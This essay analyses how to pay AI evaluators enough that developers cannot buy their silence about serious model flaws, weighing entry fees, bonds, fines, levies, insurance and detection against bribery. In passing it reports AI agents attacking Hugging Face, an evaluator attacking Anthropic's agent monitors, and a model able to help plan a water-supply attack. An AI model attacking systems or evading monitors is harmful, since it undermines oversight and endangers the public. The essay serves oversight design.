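### What evaluators have to spend

METR has disclosed more about its money than most evaluators. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) told donors that each of its primary workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes testing models, investigating incidents and assessing risks. These are pledges, not an annual budget, so METR may spend the money over several years. The increase is still large, and it shows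 that a nonprofit evaluator's income can grow quickly when donors become worried.

Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR, other independent organisations and the developers' own safety teams as feeling "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. The statement also mentions struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments ask for, which suggests that any new money would go first to testing. A reward fund for evaluators would compete with testing for that money.

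The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 to support research, had just over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million, roughly $125 million, to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In its 2024 budget, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both government figures are starting sums and may not reflect what the two bodies spend now.

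Producing a finding can cost very little. METR (2026) investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted the credits for free. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Staff time is an additional cost, but it can also be modest. In March 2026, METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

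The table compares these sums with the $500 million reward. The last column gives the longest delay for which each sum would be enough of a reward, assuming $9 million a day and a transfer cost of 2. At Anthropic's July pace of sales, those delays would be about half as long.

| Source of money | Amount | Size of the $500 million reward in comparison | Longest delay it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
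| Credits for METR's Hugging Face investigation | $400,000 | 1,250 times as large | 2 hours |
| One METR workstream in 2026 | $5 million | 100 times | 1 day |
| AI Safety Fund, in total | $10 million | 50 times | 2 days |
| Six months of commitments to METR | $71 million | 7 times | 16 days |
| Britain's starting sum in 2023 | $125 million | 4 times | 28 days |

If METR's donors had put all $71 million into a single reward, they could have outbid a developer facing a delay of about two weeks, but not one facing a delay of a month. The money would also have fallen short if the cost were averaged over many evaluations. Between March and early November 2026, METR published at least eight evaluations and reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, risk reports and monitoring systems. If each had carried the invented case's 5% chance of a $500 million reward, the expected cost would have been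 8 × $25 million, or $200 million.

The principal pays the reward and the evaluator receives it, so an evaluator's budget doesn't directly limit the reward. The budget is evidence of how little funders currently spend on evaluation, and it gives good support to the argument's sixth premise, that the bodies paying for evaluation have little money. That premise doesn't hold for governments in general. The United States or Britain could find $500 million if its legislature wanted to, and could also raise the money from developers. The reward is therefore unaffordable for the philanthropists and small public bodies that now pay for evaluation. A government could afford it, but it would be expensive and politically awkward.

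The budgets show how much a bribe might mean to the organisation receiving it. Benefits worth $500 million would be seven times what METR raised in an unusually good half-year. Providing them would cost the developer $1 billion, about 11 days of Anthropic's revenue at the first-half rate.

### Who pays for evaluation now

Outside evaluators run a minority of the published tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, with the same few organisations recurring across developers.

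A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supply most of the outside evaluators' money, and this funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. In some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps to evaluate its models. The study includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it counts a quick benchmark and a month of attacks on a model's safeguards as one evaluation each. The 68% is a share of published tests and may be a poor guide to who found the most serious problems.

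The reward still depends on how much of the testing is internal. A company can influence its own testers openly through salaries, bonuses and promotions, without resorting to secret favours. Very little value is lost in the transfer, so the transfer cost is close to 1, and the reward needed to make an employee report a $1 billion finding to an outside principal would be close to $1 billion. A reward scheme that covered only independent evaluators would cost less, but would leave out most of the testing.

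If only a few bodies pay for outside evaluation, only a few could offer a reward, and each would have to pay for findings about several developers at once. If one failed to pay a promised reward, evaluators would have few other funders to turn to.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics nevertheless object to close ties between some evaluators and the companies they would police, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging what its models can do. Both points seem fair. Such ties matter for the reward because they make favours easier to arrange, which lowers the transfer cost.

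### Would a small reward do, since bribes are often small?

The reward formula seems to conflict with known cases of corruption, in which officials have sold decisions worth millions for a holiday or a modest sum. If $5 million in benefits would silence an evaluator, a $500 million reward looks a hundred times larger than necessary.

In *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) use a model of legislators who sell their votes to offer one explanation for low bribes. A legislator who expects a bill to pass regardless of their own vote has little to lose by selling it cheaply. If all the legislators think this way, the bill passes in return for bribes smaller than the benefit to the briber, and even than the harm the legislators do to themselves by accepting.

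This explanation doesn't apply well to AI evaluation because it depends on each legislator's vote being dispensable. A single evaluator who holds the only evidence decides alone whether to disclose it. If several evaluators held the same evidence, none of them would be dispensable either, since the developer would have to silence them all.

Bribes also cost more than the anecdotes suggest. In its *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, analysed 427 cases of companies and individuals punished for bribing foreign officials. The bribes averaged 10.9% of the transaction's value and 34.5% of the profit. The share of profit is the closer match for AI, since the developer's stake is also a profit. At that share, a developer with a $1 billion stake would spend $345 million and, at a transfer cost of 2, deliver benefits worth about $172 million. The OECD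 could study only bribes that the authorities had discovered and punished, so the average for all bribes may be quite different.

The main problem with the objection is that a bribe's price shows what the official would accept when nobody was bidding against the briber, not the most the briber would have paid. A house with a single interested buyer may sell for little more than the owner's minimum, even if the buyer would have paid twice as much. The price goes up when a second buyer bids against the first.

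A reward for honest reporting competes with what the developer offers for silence. Suppose evaluators on fixed salaries would stay silent for benefits worth $5 million to them, which cost the developer $10 million. If the principal then offers $10 million for reporting, the developer can keep outbidding it until the reward reaches $500 million, regardless of what silence cost before.

If developers couldn't raise their offers, the principal could take advantage of low prices. Developers probably couldn't raise them without limit, because large favours are much harder to hide than small ones. Laffont and Tirole's formula applies the same transfer cost to every dollar, but hiding one $5 million research grant is surely easier than hiding a hundred of them. Split equally among thirty people, $500 million would be almost $17 million each, or about 0.001% of the shares of a company worth $1.5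 trillion. One share grant of that size might pass for a generous pay package, but thirty of them to people from the same evaluator would not.

If the developer could hide at most $50 million in benefits to the evaluator, a reward of $50 million would be enough, however large the developer's stake. METR's donors pledged more than that in six months, but $50 million is still five times the total size of the AI Safety Fund. The limit would depend on somebody looking for hidden benefits, because a developer that expected no scrutiny could pay as much as it liked.

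## Bonds, levies, fines and insurance as sources of the reward

The $500 million reward in the hypothetical case is far more than the donors who now fund evaluation could pay. Evaluators could instead pay for the chance to earn it, or developers could fund it through fines, levies or insurance premiums. Some of these methods would raise the developer's stake, and therefore the reward needed to prevent collusion.

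### Selling the evaluator its own reward

Tirole's 1986 paper shows that the cost of preventing collusion depends heavily on the supervisor's attitude to risk. In Proposition 3, the supervisor is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average income, so the principal can sell it the whole operation for a fixed price. As the owner, the supervisor would bear the loss from hiding the agent's faults. The price it pays offsets what it later receives, so preventing collusion costs the principal nothing.

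An entry fee would have the same effect as selling the evaluator the public's interest in safe AI, which isn't possible. Suppose the evaluator pays the principal $25 million for the right to carry out each evaluation, and receives $500 million whenever it reports a serious finding. If the chance of a finding is 5%, both sides break even on average. The evaluator still has the full $500 million incentive to report, because it has already paid the fee by the time the developer offers a bribe.

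However, the evaluator would lose $25 million in 19 evaluations out of 20. The $71 million that donors pledged to METR in six months would cover two such fees, with a 90% chance that neither evaluation would produce a reward.

Proposition 4 assumes an infinitely risk-averse supervisor, who judges a contract only by its worst outcome. Such an evaluator would pay nothing for a chance of $500 million, so the principal would bear the full average cost of the reward. In Tirole's model, secret payments reach the supervisor without loss, so the reward has to equal the agent's whole loss. That is also everything the principal would save by learning the truth, so the principal gives up on rewarding reports, and the supervisor never reveals bad news about the agent. A principal in AI might still want the report, because the harm it averts could be worth much more than the reward.

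Real evaluators fall between these extremes. The table uses a standard formula for risk aversion, in which a person's caution doesn't change with wealth. It describes each evaluator by the largest coin-toss bet that evaluator would accept.

| Coin toss the evaluator would accept | Most it would pay for a 5% chance of $500 million | Average cost left to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Win $10 million or lose $5 million | $0.5 million | $24.5 million |
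| Win $100 million or lose $50 million | $5.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Win $1 billion or lose $500 million | $19.9 million | $5.1 million |
| Any fair bet (risk-neutral) | $25 million | Nothing |

A nonprofit with thirty employees probably belongs in the first row at best, so an entry fee would recover about 2% of the cost.

### Bonds

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) suggested paying law enforcers enough to make bribes unattractive and recovering the cost through entrance fees. It also considered bonds, deposits that enforcers lose if caught taking bribes.

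Unlike a fee, a bond goes back to the evaluator if nothing goes wrong. But it has to be larger than the reward, because the evaluator loses it only if the concealment is discovered. If half of concealments are discovered, the bond must be $1 billion to create an expected loss of $500 million.

Honest evaluators could also lose their bonds. The evaluator in the example misses half of all serious flaws, and when somebody else later finds one, it is hard to tell whether the evaluator missed it or concealed it. If half of the missed flaws come to light and the principal keeps the bond every time, an honest evaluator has a 2.5% chance of losing $1 billion. Its average loss is $25 million per evaluation, the same as the entry fee.

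Bonds are rare even in ordinary jobs, where the sums are small. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) starts from a simple model in which a firm should demand a large bond from each worker and spend nothing on monitoring. Real firms do almost the opposite. For example, the Bank of America employed 20 people and spent about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division.

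Dickens and colleagues argue that workers' lack of cash doesn't fully explain why firms rarely ask for even a small bond, because most workers have some savings. Another possible reason is that an employer holding a bond is tempted to accuse an honest worker and keep the money. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity wouldn't solve this, because the employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to make the worker work harder or accept lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this temptation limits most employers, and they find legal restrictions on penalty clauses and damage to morale more convincing explanations.

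Lack of cash is a much more serious obstacle for AI evaluators, who would need to post a bond worth many times their annual income. The employer's temptation to seize the bond may also matter more. A government that wanted a domestic company's model on the market could threaten to seize an evaluator's $1 billion bond unless the evaluator softened its report.

Firms can create an informal bond by paying people less early in their careers and more later, so that they lose the later pay if they are dismissed. Akerlof and Katz (1989) find in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* that this isn't a perfect substitute for a bond paid in advance. The bond would also build up very slowly. If thirty testers each deferred $1 million a year, they would need almost 17 years to have $500 million at risk between them.

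An investor could lend the evaluator its entry fee in return for the reward. To break even on $25 million per evaluation, the investor would need the whole $500 million from each finding, so the evaluator would again earn nothing by reporting. A rich investor could instead own the evaluator and decide what it reports. The owner could bear the financial risk, but the developer might pay the testers to hide the finding from the owner.

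The reward is expensive for the principal because evaluators are averse to risk and have limited liability, so nobody can make them pay more than they own. A rich evaluator that didn't mind risk could pay for its own reward.

### Fines paid to the evaluator

The developer has the money that the evaluator lacks, so the principal could fine the developer whenever the evaluator reports a serious flaw, and give the fine to the evaluator. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes a similar proposal by Becker and Stigler, under which private enforcers would keep the fines that offenders paid. England used a version of this system for centuries, dividing the fine between the Crown and the enforcer, and gradually abandoned it in the nineteenth century.

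A fine of this kind gives the developer another reason to buy silence. If the fine is f, a report costs the developer Δ + f instead of Δ, so the developer can offer the evaluator benefits worth up to (Δ + f)/k. The algebra that follows extends Laffont and Tirole's condition and doesn't come from their paper. The fine is large enough if

f ≥ (Δ + f)/k.

Multiplying by k and collecting the terms in f gives (k − 1)f ≥ Δ, so the smallest sufficient fine is

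f = Δ/(k − 1).

In the hypothetical case, the fine has to be $1 billion, twice the original reward. The report then costs the developer $2 billion. At a transfer cost of 2, spending that much on a bribe would give the evaluator $1 billion in benefits, which the fine just matches.

| Transfer cost (k) | Reward paid from another source | Reward paid from a fine on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | No fine is large enough |
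| 1.25 | $800 million | $4 billion |
| 2 | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 4 | $250 million | $333 million |
| 20 | $50 million | $53 million |

When k is 1, each extra dollar of fine raises both the evaluator's reward and the developer's best offer by a dollar, so larger fines never bring the reward up to the offer. Fines therefore work well only when secret favours are so wasteful that the reward needed would be fairly small even without fines.

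Fines work better as a source of the reward for reporting ordinary offences. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) models an officer who catches an offender and may take a bribe to let the offender go. An offender who is reported loses only the fine, so a reward equal to the fine is always enough to prevent the bribe, and a smaller one is enough if both risk punishment for bribery. But an AI developer that is reported loses $1 billion in profit as well as any fine, so it could gain from paying a bribe larger than the fine. Giving the evaluator the whole fine therefore prevents the bribe only if enough of the developer's money would be lost in transferring it.

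Fining developers for flaws that outsiders find before release would also discourage them from allowing outside tests. A company that now voluntarily gives evaluators early access would have a good reason to stop.

### Whistleblower awards

Some people in the United States already receive large sums for reporting wrongdoing. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. In May 2023 it announced an award of almost $279 million to one person.

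A reward of several hundred million dollars is therefore at least legally and politically possible. Both programmes fund their rewards with money taken from wrongdoers, so neither needs a large budget of its own.

Copying schemes that give the informant only part of the penalty would make the problem with fines worse for AI, because the whole penalty adds to the stake. If the evaluator receives a share s of the fine f, the condition becomes sf ≥ (Δ + f)/k, and the smallest sufficient fine is Δ/(sk − 1). At a share of 30%, no fine is large enough unless k is above 3.33. If k is 4 and Δ is $1 billion, the fine would have to be $5 billion, and the evaluator would receive $1.5 billion of it.

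Whistleblower programmes can still be useful when many employees know about a fraud, because the company can't easily tell whom it has to bribe, whereas an evaluator is an obvious person to bribe. The securities programme also largely excludes accountants who learn of a violation while auditing the company, and theirs is the position closest to an AI evaluator's.

These awards also depend on a penalty for breaking the law. A developer that hands over an unreleased model for testing may have broken no law, even if the model can help someone plan an attack on a water supply. If the evaluator reports the flaw and the developer fixes it, there may be no penalty to share.

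### A levy on every evaluation

A levy avoids these problems if the developer pays it regardless of what the evaluator finds. It lowers the developer's profit equally after a clean report and a bad one, so the difference in profit is still Δ and the reward is still Δ/k. In the invented case, a levy of $25 million per evaluation would cover the average cost.

The developer could easily afford the $25 million levy. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*, reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, more than 4,000 times the levy. Dina also cites a Financial Times report that the company's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $25 million in a little over three hours.

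The fund that collects the levy would need a reserve, because the number of serious findings would vary from year to year. Suppose it covers forty evaluations a year across the industry and collects $1 billion, enough to pay for the expected two serious findings. In some years it might have to pay for three or four. If findings are independent, $2 billion would cover a year's rewards with a probability of about 95%. Developers could supply the extra $1 billion at the start, or a government could lend it.

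If the fund refilled its reserve by charging each reward to the developer whose model had the flaw, the levy would turn back into a fine, and the reward would have to be larger. If that developer pays a fraction a of the reward after a finding, the reward must be Δ/(k − a). With k at 2, this gives $500 million when the developer pays none of it and $1 billion when it pays all of it. If five companies split the bill equally, a would be 0.2 and the reward would be about $556 million, provided the other four didn't help pay for silence.

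Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also require evaluators who work with only one company to rotate after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

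The proposal is meant to pay for testing, and it would raise too little to pay for rewards as well. Five companies paying $30 million each would contribute $150 million a year, so financing one $500 million reward would take more than three years, even if none of the money went to testing. At ten times the proposed rate, they would contribute $1.5 billion a year.

Even without rewards, the fund would make some side payments harder. A developer that doesn't choose its evaluator can't promise to renew the evaluator's contract in return for silence, though it could still offer jobs, computing time or better access to future models. If losing the ability to promise renewal raised the transfer cost from 2 to 4, the required reward would fall to $250 million. But the fund would pay evaluators the same fee whatever they reported, so it wouldn't reward a damaging report.

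Koivula and Tlaie expect companies to set up the fund themselves, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would be quicker than passing a law, but companies could leave after an expensive finding, and that risk would give the fund's managers a reason to avoid such findings. A levy that funded large rewards would therefore need to be compulsory.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

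Inspection and insurance have a long history together. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the beginning of Germany's TÜV inspection system. Unlike a small evaluator, an insurer has plenty of capital and loses money if it overlooks a dangerous flaw.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance. It objects to several plans for private oversight because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Under compulsory insurance, the insurer would assess the model's risks with its own capital at stake.

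Including the insurer's expected loss in the reward formula can reduce the reward the principal has to add. Suppose the water-supply flaw has a 10% chance of leading to an attack for which the insurer would have to pay $3 billion. Keeping quiet then costs the insurer $300 million on average. If the developer can offer $500 million in benefits, the principal needs to add a reward of only $200 million. If the insurer had $5 billion at risk, its expected loss would be $500 million and it would need no reward.

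Existing insurance falls well short of that. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although accounts of the figure differed. If an insurer had $300 million at risk and the chance of an attack were 10%, it would expect to lose $30 million, and the required reward would still be $470 million.

EconoFact reports that insurers hesitate to offer more coverage partly because they lack reliable data on AI incidents, and that some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. Self-insurance might compensate victims, but it wouldn't give any independent organisation a reason to look for flaws.

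Private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the American government prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb, along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. That would help victims, but an insurer whose losses are capped has no financial reason to worry about damage above the cap.

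An insurer that finds a flaw can also charge more for cover and let the release go ahead. In the example with $3 billion of cover, it could openly raise the premium by a little over $300 million, which the developer would gladly pay to avoid a $1 billion delay. This would involve no secret deal, but the public might never hear about the flaw unless the law required the insurer to disclose it.

This might be acceptable if the insurance covered all the damage, since the expected harm of $300 million would be less than the cost of the delay. But if the attack would cause $30 billion of damage and the insurance pays at most $3 billion, the expected harm is $3 billion, three times the cost of the delay. The premium rises by only about $300 million, so the developer would release the model when it should have waited. Insurance therefore suits moderate harms better than the catastrophes that many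 frontier evaluations are designed to detect.

### Would a large prize cause false alarms?

A $500 million prize might also tempt evaluators to report problems that don't exist. Polinsky and Shavell find that high rewards prevent bribery but encourage officers to frame innocent people. Officers can also extort money by threatening to frame people, and a higher reward lets them demand more. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward may be fairly low, even though some bribery then continues.

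Their condition for framing shows how reliable the checks would have to be. An evaluator that invents a finding receives the reward if nobody exposes it, and otherwise gets no reward and pays a penalty. If the reward is $500 million and the evaluator can lose at most $71 million, the amount METR raised in six months, forgery is profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is at least 500/571, or about 88%. For a tester who acts alone and has only $1 million to lose, that chance would have to be at least about 99.8%.

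Hard evidence can be checked that reliably because other testers can repeat the questions before the principal pays. It is much harder to check whether the help was "serious", or whether an amateur could have got past the usual obstacles without it. For example, human review roughly halved METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could manage, and an evaluator whose large reward depended on the higher number might have been less strict.

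The reward could also draw testers towards the wrong flaws. Landes and Posner show that private enforcers who keep the fines tend to enforce too much. A government may set a high fine so that it needs to catch fewer offenders, but a high fine gives private enforcers a reason to pursue more of them. The AI reward has a similar fault because it depends on the developer's losses rather than on the danger to the public. A minor flaw that takes four months to fix would earn a tester more than a deadly one that takes a week.

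A principal could reduce this problem by paying only for flaws on a list of serious dangers, and only after another team had reproduced the finding. Some honest evaluators would then doubt that they would be paid, so the principal would have to promise a larger reward.

Funding the reward from a levy would reduce the doubt about whether it will be paid. A trustee who already holds the money for this purpose has much less to gain by refusing to pay than a legislature that must find $500 million after each report. The trustee would need to be independent of the developers, whose levies would be lower if the trustee rejected claims. A later legislature could still change the rules or take the reserve.

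Evaluators' doubts about being paid add little to the average cost of the reward. An evaluator that sees an 80% chance of payment must be promised $625 million, but if the fund does pay 80% of the time, the average cost remains $25 million per evaluation. If the fund always pays but evaluators still see only an 80% chance, the average cost rises to about $31 million, which is still small for the developer.

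### Affordable for whom?

With the levy, whether the reward is affordable depends on what the developer can pay. At a 5% chance of a finding and a transfer cost of 2, the levy equals 2.5% of the developer's stake, however large the stake is. A release with a $10 billion stake would require a reward of $5 billion and a levy of $250 million. The developer's ability to pay would normally grow with the levy, because a company with $10 billion to lose from a delay usually has large sales.

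The billions at stake in a release are therefore a poor reason, by themselves, to think that honest reporting costs too much. The remaining difficulty is mostly political, because only a government can make the companies pay the levy, and it would then have to let the evaluator keep the reward.

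## Detection, punishment and loss of reputation

A fine on the secret deal lowers the required reward because the developer can avoid the fine by not making the deal, whereas a fine for the flaw itself raises the required reward. The consequences the evaluator would face if the deal came out, such as prison, a ban from the profession or a ruined reputation, also lower the reward. How much these threats lower it depends mainly on the chance that somebody discovers the deal.

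### The reward when a deal may come to light

The condition derived here extends the basic model and does not appear in Tirole or in Laffont and Tirole. Mishra and Mookherjee's *Controlling Collusion and Extortion* studies a similar risk, in which a media leak may expose an inspector's bribe and both sides then pay a penalty.

Let q be the probability that the deal is discovered. If it is, the developer loses its gain from silence and pays a fine F. The evaluator suffers a loss L, the dollar equivalent of prison, a ban or disgrace.

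1. With probability 1 − q the secret holds and the developer gains Δ. With probability q it gains nothing and pays F. Before the developer pays for it, silence is therefore worth (1 − q)Δ − qF on average.
2. The developer will spend no more than that on the evaluator. At a transfer cost of k, the evaluator receives benefits worth at most [(1 − q)Δ − qF]/k.
3. The evaluator expects to lose qL on average, so the best deal it can get is worth [(1 − q)Δ − qF]/k − qL.
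4. The reward for reporting has to match that deal:

R ≥ [(1 − q)Δ − qF]/k − qL.

When q is zero, this reduces to the earlier condition, R ≥ Δ/k. When the right-hand side is zero or negative, honest reporting requires no reward.

In the invented case, Δ is $1 billion and k is 2. Suppose that exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million. With a 10% chance of exposure and no fine, silence is worth $900 million to the developer, which can then offer benefits worth $450 million. The evaluator subtracts an expected loss of $2 million, so the reward has to be $448 million. The other figures follow in the same way:

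| Chance that the deal comes to light | Reward needed with no fine | Reward needed with a $1 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million | $500 million |
| 10% | $448 million | $398 million |
| 25% | $370 million | $245 million |
| 50% | $240 million | None |
| 75% | $110 million | None |

Polinsky and Shavell derive a condition of the same form for officers who take bribes. In their model the officer receives the full value of the bribe, and the two conditions agree when k is 1.

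They also assume that the authorities return the bribe to the offender before they impose any fines. Returning it doesn't change the reward needed, because a briber who expects a refund after exposure will offer more. The public does better if the state keeps the money. With a 50% chance of exposure and no fine, confiscation would reduce the required reward from $240 million to $115 million, because the evaluator would keep the bribe only half the time. Confiscation doesn't work when the bribe is a job promised for next year. If the deal is exposed before then, the developer doesn't provide the job, which has the same effect as a refund.

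### Why detection matters more than the size of the penalty

The table shows that heavy penalties achieve little when exposure is unlikely. At a 10% chance of exposure, doubling the evaluator's loss from $20 million to $40 million reduces the reward by only $2 million, and a $1 billion fine on the developer reduces it by $50 million. Raising the chance of exposure to 50%, with no fine, reduces it by $208 million, mostly because the developer fears losing the gain it paid for.

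Better detection would save $208 million per serious finding, which is worth about $10 million per evaluation if one evaluation in twenty produces such a finding. The principal could spend that much on investigators who compare an evaluator's test records with its report, or on a second team that repeats some of the tests.

Polinsky and Shavell reach a different conclusion about the cheapest mixture of the two. In their model, the fine for bribery should be as large as the offender can pay, because the state can then deter just as much bribery while spending less on detection. The fine that would remove the need for any reward is Δ/q − Δ − kL, which is $960 million at a 50% chance of exposure, about $9 billion at 10% and about $99 billion at 1%. A frontier developer can pay a great deal, and Anthropic's cash at the end of June 2026 would have covered even the $99 billion fine.

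A court seems very unlikely to impose a fine of $99 billion. It could destroy the company, along with the jobs and savings of people who knew nothing about the deal, and a government that relied on the company's models would also have reason to settle for less. If developers foresee this, the formula should use the much smaller fine they expect to pay.

The timing of exposure matters too. So far the developer loses its whole gain when the deal comes out. But if the truth emerges two years later, after newer models have replaced the one with the flaw, the developer has already earned its extra $1 billion and there is nothing left to withdraw. Silence is then worth Δ − qF, and the condition becomes

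R ≥ (Δ − qF)/k − qL.

With a 50% chance of exposure and no fine, the required reward is $490 million instead of $240 million, because late detection does almost nothing to lower it without a penalty. A $1 billion fine would bring the reward back to $240 million, and a $1.96 billion fine would eliminate the need for one. A law that made developers pay a fine and hand over the profit from concealment, however late, would restore most of the deterrence lost to the delay.

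A high chance of inspection can also be a poor guide to q. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes his experiment in Indonesia, where villages received money to build roads. Officials told a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their projects, while the usual chance was 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads and worked out what the roads should have cost. About 28% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing in the ordinary villages, compared with 19% in the villages that expected an audit.

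The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of it was poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which was too weak as evidence to support a prosecution. Olken also found that relatives of the project head became more likely to get paid work on audited projects. So the audits reduced theft but probably encouraged a favour that was harder to punish. A job offer to an AI evaluator's lead tester could be hard to punish in the same way.

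Monitoring also has to be sustained. Olken describes Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of a crackdown on corruption that began in Buenos Aires hospitals in 1996. The prices the hospitals paid for supplies fell by almost 15% during the first nine months. When monitoring became less intense, prices rose again, to about 10% below their old level.

### Prison and professional bans

A fine can't take more than a person owns, so for an employee with $1 million in savings, a fine of $10 million is no worse than a fine of $1 million. Mishra and Mookherjee suggest that such limits on wealth, together with people's dislike of risk, are at the root of real corruption problems. A prison sentence doesn't depend on wealth, since a tester with no savings can serve two years just as a rich one can.

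Prison can also outweigh very large bribes, because extra money matters less the more a person has. Suppose a tester owns $1 million, values each doubling of that wealth equally, and would need ten doublings to accept being guaranteed to go to prison, with the disgrace that comes with it. At a 50% chance of prison, the tester would need five doublings, which means a bribe of $31 million. If prison seemed twice as bad, the tester would need ten doublings at the same odds, which means a bribe of more than $1 billion.

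At a 50% chance of prison, this tester would refuse even an equal share of the $500 million, about $17 million. At a 10% chance, a single doubling is enough, so a bribe of $1 million would succeed. These preferences are invented, and people vary widely in how much they fear prison, but the example suggests that prison needs a fair chance of detection to deter people, as much as fines do.

Losing a good job is a milder punishment. Becker and Stigler worked out how much better than the alternatives a job must be before the holder will refuse a bribe. Olken gives their condition, which in the present notation is

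extra value of the job = bribe × (1 − q)/q.

If the chance of detection is even, the threat of dismissal deters a $100,000 bribe only when the evaluator's job is worth $100,000 more than the next best one. Many jobs probably are worth that much more over a few years. To deter a $17 million bribe, the job has to be worth $17 million more, or about $150 million more if the chance of detection is 10%. The threat of dismissal can therefore deter ordinary favours but not the offers that a developer could make over a major release.

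A ban from the whole industry hurts the tester more than dismissal does. It also makes a developer's promise of a job, one of the likeliest side payments, worth much less, because the tester couldn't take the job if the deal were discovered. But many favours would go to the evaluator as an organisation, such as grants, computing time or early access to models. An organisation can't go to prison. Its managers can, but prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone in particular had committed a crime, since no individual would personally receive the favours.

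Harsh penalties also frighten honest people because, like the loss of a bond, they could fall on an evaluator that only missed a flaw. In the invented case, a missed flaw later comes to light in 2.5% of evaluations. Suppose investigators wrongly conclude in one of every fifty such cases that the evaluator knowingly hid the flaw. A tester who works on twenty evaluations a year then has a 1% chance each year of being punished for an honest mistake. Few people would accept that risk if the punishment were prison, and those with other good offers would probably leave first.

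Evaluators who stayed might protect themselves by searching less, since they can't be guilty of concealing a problem they never found. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) find a related effect in a model of a factory and a pollution inspector. Raising the penalty for corruption may cause the factory to pollute more, because the hope of a bribe gives the inspector a reason to look for pollution and a higher penalty can weaken that reason. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that society should wipe out corruption, because bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors. Their result implies that a principal who relies on punishment needs another way to make evaluators search.

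Safeguards against wrongful conviction would protect honest evaluators, but they would also let some guilty ones escape punishment. The fairest evidence is probably a record, such as the saved conversations about the water supply, showing that the evaluator had the finding before filing a clean report.

### The generic drug scandal

A case from American drug regulation provides a test of these penalties, because the payments and sentences are known. Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. In the 1980s, several generic drug makers gave money and gifts to the FDA chemists who reviewed their applications. Pink Sheet, a newsletter about the drug industry, reported that one supervisory chemist, Charles Chang, received almost $78,000, including $23,000 in cash from the head of one company and $25,000 worth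 of benefits from another.

Mylan, a competing generic manufacturer, uncovered the payments. It believed the FDA was treating its applications unfairly and hired private detectives. According to Pink Sheet, Mylan took photographs and documents to a congressional subcommittee in June 1988, about three years after the hostility reportedly began. Investigators searched Chang's home the following month. Within two weeks he had agreed to plead guilty and cooperate, and he later recorded conversations with the executives who had paid him.

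The first charges followed in April 1989. Pink Sheet listed most of the sentences as of November 1990, and its article *PAR/QUAD FINED OVER $400,000 FOR ILLEGAL GRATUITIES PAID BY FORMER EXECS* reports the sentences given to two companies and their managers. Several of the guilty received work release, which let them leave custody to work at a job while serving their sentences.

| Who | What they took or paid | Sentence |
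|---|---|---|
| Charles Chang, FDA supervisory chemist | Took almost $78,000 | One year of work release and a $10,000 fine |
| Jan Sturm, FDA safety officer | Took $20,000 | 60 days of work release and a $5,000 fine |
| David Brancato, FDA chemist | Took about $4,300 | 30 days of work release |
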